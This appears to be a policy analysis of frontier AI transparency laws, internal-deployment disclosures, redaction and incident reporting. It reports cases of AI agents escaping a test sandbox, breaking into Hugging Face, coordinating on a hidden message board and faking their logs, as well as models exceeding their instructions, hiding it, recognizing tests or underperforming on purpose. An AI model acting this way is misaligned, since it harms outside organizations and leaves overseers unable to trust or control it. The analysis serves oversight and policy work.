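Now suppose the model recognizes 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. A faulty model would then pass all 100 tests about 78% of the time, so the tester can lower the estimate only from 10% to 8%. The published result would be "no misbehavior in 100 tests" in both cases.

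Bad behavior in a test can also mislead, because a model may break a rule it would otherwise follow if it detects that nothing real is at stake. In either case, a company should report how often the model appeared to recognize the test and describe the evidence that it did.

Records of a model's reasoning can help show whether it is underperforming on purpose. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this helped show that the model was probably not doing so. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Only the developer has records of real work inside the company, which are better evidence than staged tests if somebody examines them.

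### Why a report at release comes too late

The state laws require a transparency report when a company deploys a model. They define deployment as making the model available to a third party, which excludes the company's own staff. Staff usually get the strongest models first and give them access that no customer would have. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was widely used inside the company before its release, and staff at several laboratories now use models to write the code and training data for later models. A fault or deliberate sabotage could pass into a successor before the public had heard of either model.

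Events at OpenAI in August 2026 show how much can happen before a model is released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that the company had recently had a security incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and internal use in which models had access to tools. The expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. SB 53 would not have required a public report on Astra until its release, so another company might have chosen not to publish this information.

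Anthropic goes further in its own rules. It promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analyzed publicly. At a minimum, its regular risk reports cover internal models that do large-scale research with full autonomy. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, not when staff start using the model, so a firm that copied this rule could delay publication by prolonging its assessment.

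### Four headings for internal use

The laws require companies to assess the risks of internal use but don't specify what to disclose about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a list of disclosures under four headings. The list covers any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's systems, even if the public can also use it. Earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. The broader definition makes sense for this risk because a released model with access to the training code can do more damage than an unreleased one without it.

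| Heading | Examples of what to disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are ahead; scores on AI research tasks; their share of internal computing | Outsiders can see how fast capabilities are growing | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; how much of their work people review | Outsiders can judge how far an accident could spread | Competitors learn its methods; critics learn how little people supervise |
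| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, stress tests, and scores on tests of misalignment | Experts can find weaknesses | The details could help an attacker or a misaligned model |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and planned responses to bad behavior | Outsiders can judge whether anyone would notice and stop misuse | Companies may avoid looking for problems that they would have to disclose |

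Under capabilities, Charnock and colleagues suggest two public benchmarks, RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering. They acknowledge that the strongest models may be close to the maximum score on both, so the scores will probably become less useful just as internal models become more dangerous. A plain description of where an internal model is ahead of the public one would stay useful for longer. Publishing how much computing power goes to automated research could encourage a race, because a company that learned its rival had moved half its computing power there might do the same. Charnock and colleagues would give such figures to regulators or independent evaluators and publish only a general summary.

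The disclosures about usage are the most informative of the four for long-range autonomy. They show what a company lets its models do alone, while a time horizon shows only what a model could do. Suppose one company's models usually work for 20 minutes before someone checks on them, while another's run over a weekend with permission to change the training code. The second company has more to explain, even if the two models have the same horizon. Disclosing this could embarrass the company, but that is a weak reason for secrecy if its models really are poorly supervised.

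Among safety mitigations, Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes a model's behavior, which a company can usually describe publicly, from the specific monitors that catch violations, which it often can't. Outside review of the monitors is still worthwhile. For example, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses, which Anthropic could fix without making them public.

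The governance heading also covers misuse by people, since a small group of employees with sole access to a very capable model could use it for their own ends. A less obvious danger is that a company might cite a competitor's weaker rules as a reason not to improve its own.

Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think would burden companies little: which bad behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews and how. That proportion is the only number in the list and the easiest item to manipulate. A company could report that experts review 100% of changes even if one engineer approves 300 a day with little scrutiny. The number of faults reviewers found would show whether they were checking carefully, though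 Charnock and colleagues think a company may need to give that number to regulators privately.

They prefer a separate regular report to a section in each system card, because much internal use is unrelated to any particular release. The report would appear every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify it, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because the written record could later be used against them. This argument seems optimistic unless somebody compares the record with the facts, as METR has begun to do in reviewing Anthropic's risk report.

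### The summaries for California and New York

California and New York already require a regular report of this kind, although the public doesn't see it. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The New York State Senate text requires the same summary to be sent to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

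Both states allow a different schedule. In California, the developer specifies "another reasonable schedule" and notifies the office in writing. In New York, the developer has to request the schedule and get the office's agreement. California's office could presumably object that a schedule was unreasonable, but it would have to take the initiative.

The reporting schedule matters because models improve quickly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year. An annual summary might describe models that staff stopped using long ago. A sensible compromise would be to allow a longer interval between reports only if the developer promised to report within days of giving its staff a significantly more capable model.

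The statutes do not specify what the summary must contain, and the phrase "any assessment" may allow a company that made no assessment in a given quarter to send nothing. However, the company must explain in its safety framework how it assesses internal use, and the law requires it to follow that framework. A company that commits to quarterly assessments in its framework would therefore have an assessment to summarize every quarter.

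The example below shows what a useful one-page summary might contain. The company and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Example Labs: internal-use summary, January 1 to March 31, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Models | Model A, public since November. Model B, unreleased; staff have used it since February 9. |
| Main change | Model B is much better than Model A at finding software flaws and at research that takes several days. |
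| Time horizon | Model B: 40 hours at 50% success (95% interval 18 to 110) and 6 hours at 80%. Model A: 24 and 4 hours. We excluded runs in which the model cheated. |
| Automated research | We estimate that model progress is 1.6 times as fast as in 2024 (range 1.1 to 2.4). AI probably caused about half of the increase. |
| Usage | Coding, experiments, training data and drafting safety tests. The median run lasted 40 minutes without human input, the longest 61 hours. |
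| Human review | Experts reviewed 4,320 of 6,000 changes to training code (72%) and found 95 serious faults. Another model reviewed the rest. |
| Behavior in real use | Monitors flagged 412 of 1.3 million runs. Staff confirmed that the model exceeded its instructions in 31, and hid this in 2. It caused no harm outside the company. |
| Check on the monitors | Staff read 2,000 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and found 1 violation. |
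| Behavior in tests | No serious violations in 400 staged tests. Model B appeared to suspect a test in 152 of them. |
| Safeguards | Monitors cover 94% of runs with access to tools. We will cover the rest by April 30 and have barred Model B from them until then. |
| Outside testing | An independent team spent two weeks testing the monitors and found three weaknesses. We have repaired two. |
| Access and limits | 640 employees can use Model B. It may not change its own training or release code to customers without human approval. |
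| Conclusion | We judge the catastrophic risk to be low, mainly because Model B can't yet carry out a long plan reliably without detection. One of five reviewers disagreed and thought the evidence too weak. |
| What would change our view | A time horizon above 15 hours at 80% success, or any confirmed attempt to disable monitoring. |
| Next summary | June 30, or within 7 days of giving a more capable model to staff. |

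The check on the monitors is the most revealing line. At a rate of one violation in 2,000 unflagged runs, the monitors would have missed about 650 violations in 1.3 million runs, far more than the 31 that staff confirmed. Because this estimate rests on a single case, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 3,600. An official who noticed this could ask the company to read 20,000 more runs before the next summary, but would have had no reason to ask if the company had reported only the 31 confirmed cases.

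## Deciding what the public sees, what only government sees and what is withheld

An internal-use summary like the one from Example Labs goes to a state office in confidence. Most of a developer's other findings go into public documents, and the developer has to decide how much of each to include. It can publish a finding, give it to a regulator in confidence, show it to vetted evaluators (outside specialists who have agreed to protect secrets), or keep it inside the company.

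### The ten matters in a safety framework

The safety framework comes first because the later documents apply its rules. SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) lists ten matters that a large frontier developer's framework must cover. The examples in the table are invented, but each is specific enough for an outsider to check later whether the company did what it promised.

| What the framework must describe | A statement that readers could check |
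|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | "We follow this standard except for section 7, for the following reason." |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | "Success in 10 of 20 runs on a fully updated cyber range with an active security team." |
| Safeguards that the test results call for | "Above that threshold, we release the model only if our filters stop 95% of test attacks." |
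| Review before release or extensive internal use | "The safety committee votes, and we publish the count. 'Extensive' means more than 50 staff." |
| Use of outside assessors | "One outside team gets three weeks with a version without safeguards." |
| Updates to the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report | "We publish a new report if any danger score rises by 10 points." |
| Protection of unreleased model files | "Nobody can copy the files without approval from two other people." |
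| Response to critical safety incidents | "A duty officer can cut off all access within 30 minutes. We practice this twice a year." |
| Internal governance | "The chief risk officer reports to the board and can block a release." |
| Risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | "We assess every model before giving it to staff, and again each quarter." |

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these ten matters. The New York State Senate text is a little stricter, requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither law sets a minimum standard for any of them.

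The legal duty to follow the framework also gives companies a reason to write it vaguely. If a company promises that its filters will stop 95% of attacks, it breaks the law by releasing a model whose filters stop 93%, but if it promises only "appropriate" filters, it could release the same model with filters that stop 60% and argue that they were appropriate.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, but it still treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. When Anthropic makes a strong promise, it matters which document contains it, because SB 53 requires the company to comply only with the framework. However, the law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

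### How the published frameworks score

The most detailed comparison of frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentioned the subject and 100% if the treatment was exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores. The team published its reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so companies can check the basis for any score they dispute.

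| Area | Median score | Highest company score | Best promises combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion. Even that framework would score only 54%, partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. But a typical company, which scores 18%, could triple its score by adopting commitments that its competitors have already published.

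The frameworks were especially vague about how much risk is too much. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining this limit in terms an outsider could verify, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Some companies measured their own risk against their competitors'. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. If every company did this, each could lower its standards because the others had.

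Some promises also became vaguer between versions. Google DeepMind's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in many of its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a justification for every material change to a framework it covers.

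The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company could also get full marks for a clear threshold that is far too high. The ranking depends on this method. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model cards, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

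Anthropic has since changed another threshold, the one for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers only those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's models may well have met the old threshold, since the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that they may give threat actors significant uplift.

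### What makes a system card informative

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. It must also summarize how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. The law encourages but does not require companies to match the industry's best practice. A company could therefore write, "We assessed cyber risk under our framework and found it acceptable," and argue that it had summarized both the assessment and the result. A useful model card gives the score, the threshold and the test conditions.

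SB 53 requires these summaries for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version, but the developer decides in its framework what counts as substantial. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is narrower. It would require a card only if a model was materially more capable in one of the four risk categories than the company's earlier models, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. This would save work on minor releases, but readers would have no evidence for a company's decision that a new model was not materially more capable. A short notice with the model's main danger scores would fix this.

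### What makes a risk report informative

The state laws do not require a public risk report. Anthropic's proposal would require one at least every six months, covering all models a developer offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The report would describe the models' dangerous capabilities, how those could lead to catastrophe, the safeguards, and the remaining risk.

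Anthropic already publishes such reports voluntarily. The misalignment section of its August 2026 *Risk Report* divides the argument into eight main claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This makes the report easier to criticize, because a reader who rejects one claim can see which conclusions depend on it. Anthropic also listed limitations, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and published Claude's review of the assessment.

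In the report, Anthropic also disclosed some embarrassing facts, including the 133 million chats without biological weapons filters and a flaw in its training data. According to a news item on the investment platform Webull, the flaw caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviors that it was only supposed to learn to flag.

Risk reports are often vague when they express probability in words. Suppose a company has three independent safeguards and calls each one "somewhat likely" to stop an attack. If that means 60%, all three fail 6.4% of the time (0.4^3). If it means 80%, all three fail 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). Two careful readers could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight from the same sentence. Giving a range of probabilities for each phrase would prevent this.

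Redactions can also hide the subject of the withheld text. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report identifies one item only as "Appendix redacted". METR's review copy included five passages that the public version left out.

### The rules for redaction

California and New York allow a developer to redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the original text for five years.

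A black bar labeled "security" barely meets this duty. Here is an invented example of a better notice:

> We removed 180 words that explain how a coding agent could avoid our monitoring. Publishing them could help a dishonest employee or a misaligned model. The weakness affects 6% of runs and raises our estimate of the risk slightly. We expect to fix it by April 30 and will then publish a description.

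The notice states how much text is missing, what it concerns, whether it changes the conclusion and when the reason for secrecy will end. Evaluators can also say whether redactions affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

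The legal rules have two gaps. First, they cover only documents that a company publishes to comply with the law, so they probably don't apply to a voluntary risk report. Webull reports that Anthropic's updated policy requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, which partly fills this gap. Second, neither law requires a company to send the regulator the unredacted original, so California officials ordinarily read the same redacted framework and system card as everyone else. They might obtain the missing text in an investigation, but they would first need a reason to suspect an improper redaction.

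### What happens to documents in government files

Developers send the state offices confidential incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. California must take "all necessary precautions" to protect the summaries and show them only to staff with a specific need to know. New York must take "all reasonable precautions" and limit access to authorized staff. Both states also exempt the reports and summaries from their public-records laws, which would otherwise let a journalist or a competitor request them.

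New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, because the legislature clearly meant to protect these documents. Still, a company about to send its first summary would have good reason to ask for a correction.

Officials may need to share what they receive with other government bodies. New York's office can pass on both incident reports and summaries, and its exemption from public disclosure still applies after the transfer. California's law expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports but doesn't mention summaries. Neither state can exempt a document in a federal agency's files from the federal Freedom of Information Act, so the agency could withhold it only under that act's own exemptions, which include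 one for trade secrets and confidential business information.

The public may learn little from the summaries, even in general terms. California's annual report to its legislature will cover incidents but not internal use. New York's report, due from 2028, may include anything the office writing it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. For example, the office could report, without naming developers, that three of five leave some internal use unmonitored.

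The European code gives the regulator much more information than it gives the public. Stelling and colleagues note that developers that sign it must send the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a detailed report on each model. The AI Office can therefore check whether a company's public summary omits something important, which California's office usually can't do. But Europeans may have less to read, because the code requires companies to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to publish a redacted version and send the regulator the original.

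### Sorting an invented risk report

Suppose Example Labs has finished the full version of a risk report and now has to decide who may read each part.

| Item in the full report | Who gets all of it | What the public gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment that the risk is low, with one of five reviewers dissenting | Public | All of it | Nobody can use it to do harm, and readers need it to judge the rest |
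| 9 successes in 12 runs on a cyber range, at a median cost of $210 | Public | All of it | Readers can compare it with the threshold, and attackers gain little |
| Misuse filters left off for three weeks by mistake | Public | All of it, once the filters are back on | Embarrassment is not a ground for redaction |
| 240 test questions about biological weapons | Vetted evaluators | The scores and one example without dangerous details | Publication would spoil the test and might help a misuser |
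| Attacks that get past the misuse filters | Vetted evaluators | The share of attacks that succeeded | Others could copy the attacks |
| A monitoring gap that affects 6% of runs, and how to exploit it | Vetted evaluators | The 6% and the repair date | The method could help an employee or a model avoid monitoring |
| The stage of making a weapon at which the model's advice fails | Regulator's biosecurity specialists | Whether they think that stage is a serious barrier | A misuser would learn where to seek other help |
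| Number of parameters and training tokens | Regulator | Whether training took more than 10^26 operations | Competitors could use the details, but officials may need to check that the law applies |
| Exact share of computing power spent on automated research | Regulator and vetted evaluators | A rough range | The exact figure could encourage a race |
| An unpatched flaw in widely used software | The software's maintainers | The number of unpatched flaws and the date the delay ends | The maintainers can repair it |
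| A new training method | Nobody outside the company | How much it improved the model's dangerous capabilities | Readers need to know its effect, not how to copy it |
| Names of the 14 people who can copy the model's files | Nobody outside the company | The number of people | Spies could bribe or threaten them |

Most of the sensitive items contain both a finding and a method. A company can usually publish the finding, such as how many attacks got past its filters, and restrict the method. For example, Anthropic's August report acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses out of the public version so that they would not appear in search results or training data.

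The regulator does not always need to see more than the evaluators do. An official deciding whether a company followed its framework has little use for 240 biology questions, and an evaluator may lack the security clearance to read a classified assessment. Details of the unpatched flaw should go to the software's maintainers, because neither officials nor evaluators can repair it.

Anthropic's proposal would bar evaluators from disclosing a model's size, architecture or cost. Readers would lose little, because they can judge a model's danger better from its test results. But size and training data determine whether the law applies, so a company that claims to be just below the threshold should have to show the regulator its calculation.

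### Would a public reader reach the same conclusion?

Under Anthropic's proposed standard for the whole risk report, a reader with only public information should be able to understand most of the reasoning and reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with full access. This is better than counting redactions, because a short redaction can matter more than a long one.

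METR's reviews of the August report are a rough test of this standard because METR saw material that the public did not. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

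They reached a similar conclusion about the level of risk, but the withheld examples changed their view of one of the main safeguards. That matters for the next model because the risk may stay low as models improve if good monitoring is keeping it low, but will probably rise if it is low only because current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

The result for automated research was similar. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, so a public reader could not follow most of the reasoning. On both subjects, the August report seems to have met the part of the standard about the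 level of risk, but did not clearly meet the part about the reasoning.

METR's reviews are only a rough test, because the reviewers knew Anthropic's conclusion before they formed their own. A company could run a fairer test by removing its conclusions from the public and full versions and giving each version to a separate group of ten specialists. Each specialist would estimate the chance of a catastrophe in the next six months. Median estimates of 0.2% and 0.3% would be similar enough for most purposes, but 0.2% and 2% would be too far apart, even if both groups called the risk "low".

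The test has to cover all the redactions together. Suppose a report leaves out five passages, each of which would raise a reader's estimate of the risk by 40%. The company could argue that no single passage changes the conclusion much, but all five together would multiply the estimate by 1.4^5, or about 5.4.

### Secrecy, trade secrets and leaks

Companies sometimes defend redactions by arguing that knowing how their safeguards work would help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues reply that computer security has already shown the weakness of "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers' ignorance. Attackers often work out how a protection works anyway, while secrecy keeps away outsiders who could have found and reported its faults. A good lock should hold even if a burglar has its blueprints, as long as he doesn't have the key. Bommasani and colleagues would therefore publish general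 information about risks and use coordinated disclosure for specific vulnerabilities.

This is a strong argument for publishing the general design of safeguards, but a weaker one for publishing the exact rules of a misuse filter. A filter has no separate key to keep secret, so someone who knows exactly what it blocks is close to getting past it. The argument also doesn't support publishing dangerous biological methods, because publishing them wouldn't let anyone fix the danger.

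Trade secrets need a different test, because publishing them mostly harms the company. Under California law, a trade secret is, broadly, information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. For instance, a developer could hardly claim that using AI to monitor AI agents is a secret when its competitors do the same.

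The state laws let a company redact information that really is secret, even when the public has a strong need for it. Anthropic set itself a stricter rule in its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, redacting commercial information only where the public benefit of publishing it would not justify the loss to the company. The difference matters most for automated research, because the records that best show how fast a company's models are improving are often the ones its competitors would most like to see.

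Companies have an incentive to redact too much, and the public can't easily tell when they do. Requiring them to send the originals to a regulator would discourage this, but it would also create more copies to steal. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give sensitive commercial information to government at little risk if the government protects it well. Protecting it gets harder as more offices get copies. If six offices and evaluators each hold a copy, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%.

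The damage from a leak would depend on its contents. A stolen parameter count might reduce the company's lead over competitors, while a stolen method for getting past biology filters could result in deaths. A company could therefore send the regulator the commercially sensitive passages and let officials read the most dangerous ones at the company's offices, without making copies. Officials could then record whether each redaction was necessary without keeping the secret in their files.

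## Reporting incidents

Companies can plan frameworks, system cards and risk reports months ahead, but an incident report follows an unplanned event, and the company often writes it while still working out what happened. The law therefore has to settle in advance which events companies must report and how quickly.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

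- Theft or tampering: someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

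Illinois uses the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

If someone stole a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states until somebody was hurt. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. The thieves might use the model for a year before it hurt anyone, and the developer might then have no way to connect the injury with the theft. The developer also wouldn't have to report a model that escaped its control for a week if the model didn't injure or deceive anyone.

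The thresholds for harm are also uneven. After a theft or a loss of control, a single injury, such as a broken arm, is enough to require a report. Misuse by an ordinary customer fits only the category of catastrophic harm, which seems to require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. On the natural reading, if a novice made a pathogen with a model's help and killed three people, the developer wouldn't have to report it.

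Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would make the theft of model files reportable even if it injured nobody. The company's July 2025 proposal contained no duty to report incidents. The Great American AI Act draft had no "single incident" limit, so a reporting duty based on its definition of catastrophic risk could also cover harm that builds up over many small events.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and have companies report theft and loss of control even when no harm results, along with unexpected events that reveal a dangerous capability or a failure of safeguards. They also object to the deception category, under which a company must report only if it knows that its model was deceptive and that the event increased catastrophic risk. Officials need the report to find out those two things.

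### From discovery to the first report

| | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Optional |
| New York | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours | Optional |
| EU code | Learning that the company's model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

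Illinois also sets a deadline of 72 hours. New York's "reasonable belief" test stops a company from delaying its report by never reaching a formal conclusion. California's law has no such test, so a company could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers agree that it was one. In both New York and California, the deadline depends on what the company knows, so a company that never reads its logs may never have to report an incident.

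If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both California and New York require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The rule doesn't cover events that have yet to meet the definition of a critical safety incident. For example, if thieves took a model's weights and announced an attack for the next morning, the theft would not yet meet the definition because it had not injured anyone, so the 24-hour rule would not apply.

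The first report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. This invented example seems to satisfy both laws:

> On July 2, a model deceived us to get around our monitoring during internal use. We consider this a critical safety incident because it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An official who received this would not know which model was involved, whether it was still running, or whether it had affected anyone outside the company. Arnold and Llerena would also ask how the developer detected the event, whether it had seen similar ones before, and how soon it warned the people affected.

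If the developer learns more later, it "may" file an amended report. A company that first reported one compromised network and then found 40 more would have no clear duty to update its report. The European code is better here because it requires follow-up reports.

### Who receives the reports

California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and New York's will go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Public reports could matter a good deal, because the victim of an attack may notice it before the developer does.

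Officials may pass the reports on. California officials can send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office can decide how much weight to give those risks, and must consider telling the attorney general. Neither law sets up a way to warn other AI developers, who may be running the same tests with the same fault.

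Both states can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. New York would still get a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. California's law doesn't require a copy, so its office could know less than it does now.

The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so the public gets only an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. California's summaries start in 2027 and New York's in 2028. Anonymizing will be difficult with so few companies. If California received one report in a year, officials could hardly describe the incident without revealing which company was involved, and readers would learn almost nothing from the count alone. A broader reporting duty would produce more reports, which would make the summaries more useful and individual companies harder to identify.

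### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with the usual misuse filters off. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

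Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents had carried it out. It disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

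More came out in late August, when METR and Redwood Research published a review that OpenAI had allowed. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board that agents used, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

The incident caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He gave no explanation in the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then went through the thresholds for computation, spending, casualties and damage, but neither she nor Snow mentioned deception. The summary of the reporting duty in the Assembly's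 background paper also omitted that category.

The agents' possible deception of OpenAI deserved more attention. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but the faked logs make it much more likely that they deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. KQED thought the law excluded the incident because it happened during a safety evaluation, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking.

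The remaining question is whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest part of the definition to satisfy, because the damage was limited and the link to any future catastrophe is weak. But under the law, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the ways a catastrophe can arise, and hundreds of agents took part in one here. The statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase. It seems at least arguable that OpenAI had a duty to report, and Snow's statement came before the best evidence for that view was public.

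California's 15-day reporting deadline was also a problem, because deciding whether an incident meets the definition can take longer. If the incident was reportable and OpenAI had discovered it by July 21, the deadline was August 5. At the hearing on August 10, OpenAI's witness said that he couldn't yet give a definite legal classification because the investigation was still under way.

### Anthropic's three cases

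OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

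The earliest of these events happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three cases by July 24. On July 27 it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organizations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. Its account, published on July 30, mentions no report to a government body.

| Part of the definition | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases |
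|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | None known | None known |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No | No |
| Model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Probably | No sign of it |
| Outside a test designed to elicit deception | Probably | Yes |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Reportable in California? | Arguable, though Cal OES says no | Almost certainly not |

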